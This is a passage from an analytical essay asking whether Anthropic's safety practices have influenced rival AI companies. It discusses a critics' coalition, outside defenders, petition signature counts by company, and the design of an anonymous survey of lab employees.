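The breadth of the coalition is less persuasive than it looks, because its members want such different things. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wants AI development to stop. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to object to Anthropic speeding it up. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, says the signatories disagree on almost everything but all recognise the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is for the greater good. That criticism concerns power, and it could be correct whether or not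 the race to the top raises safety standards.

A few signatories could offer new evidence on whether Anthropic has influenced its rivals. Babuschkin would know whether xAI ever adopted a safeguard because of Anthropic, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, might know whether OpenAI did. Their answers would be more useful here than the other 400 or so signatures.

### Defenders outside the company

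People who don't work at Anthropic seldom defend the race to the top in any detail. They more often say that Anthropic is better than the alternatives. The undated personal note *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* is a good example, because its writer used to attack the company and now regrets it. The writer advises engineers who are determined to make AI more capable to do so at Anthropic, with DeepMind as the second choice, citing Anthropic's safety teams, better safety culture and sacrifices that signal the company cares.

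This change of mind deserves some weight, since people don't enjoy admitting that they were unfair. But the advice assumes that the engineers will work on capabilities somewhere and is about which employer would do the least harm with their work, so it would be good advice even if no rival had ever copied anything from Anthropic.

### What nobody has asked the rivals

No current or former employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to have said publicly whether Anthropic changed what their company did, though such a remark could be easy to miss in a long interview or an old social media post. The closest thing so far is probably Pachocki's proposal, which links to Amodei's September essay.

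No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers on the question either. Petitions are a poor substitute, because they count only the people who agree. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the best-known one, the July statement on pacing the frontier. A day earlier, 533 of its 1,134 signatures came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. So several hundred people at rival companies shared Anthropic's concern about pace, but the petition didn't record where their concern came from.

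A good survey would ask people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI about decisions they took part in: when their company adopted a particular safeguard, what reasons managers gave, and whether anyone mentioned a competitor. Asking only whether Anthropic had raised the industry's standards would mostly measure its reputation. The survey would have to keep answers anonymous and include former employees.

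The survey should also ask about a few practices that Anthropic didn't pioneer, such as Google DeepMind's new protections against theft by insiders. If 30% of respondents credited Anthropic with a safeguard it had pioneered and 5% credited it with one it hadn't, that would be good evidence of influence. If the second figure were 28%, respondents would probably be repeating what they had heard about Anthropic in general.
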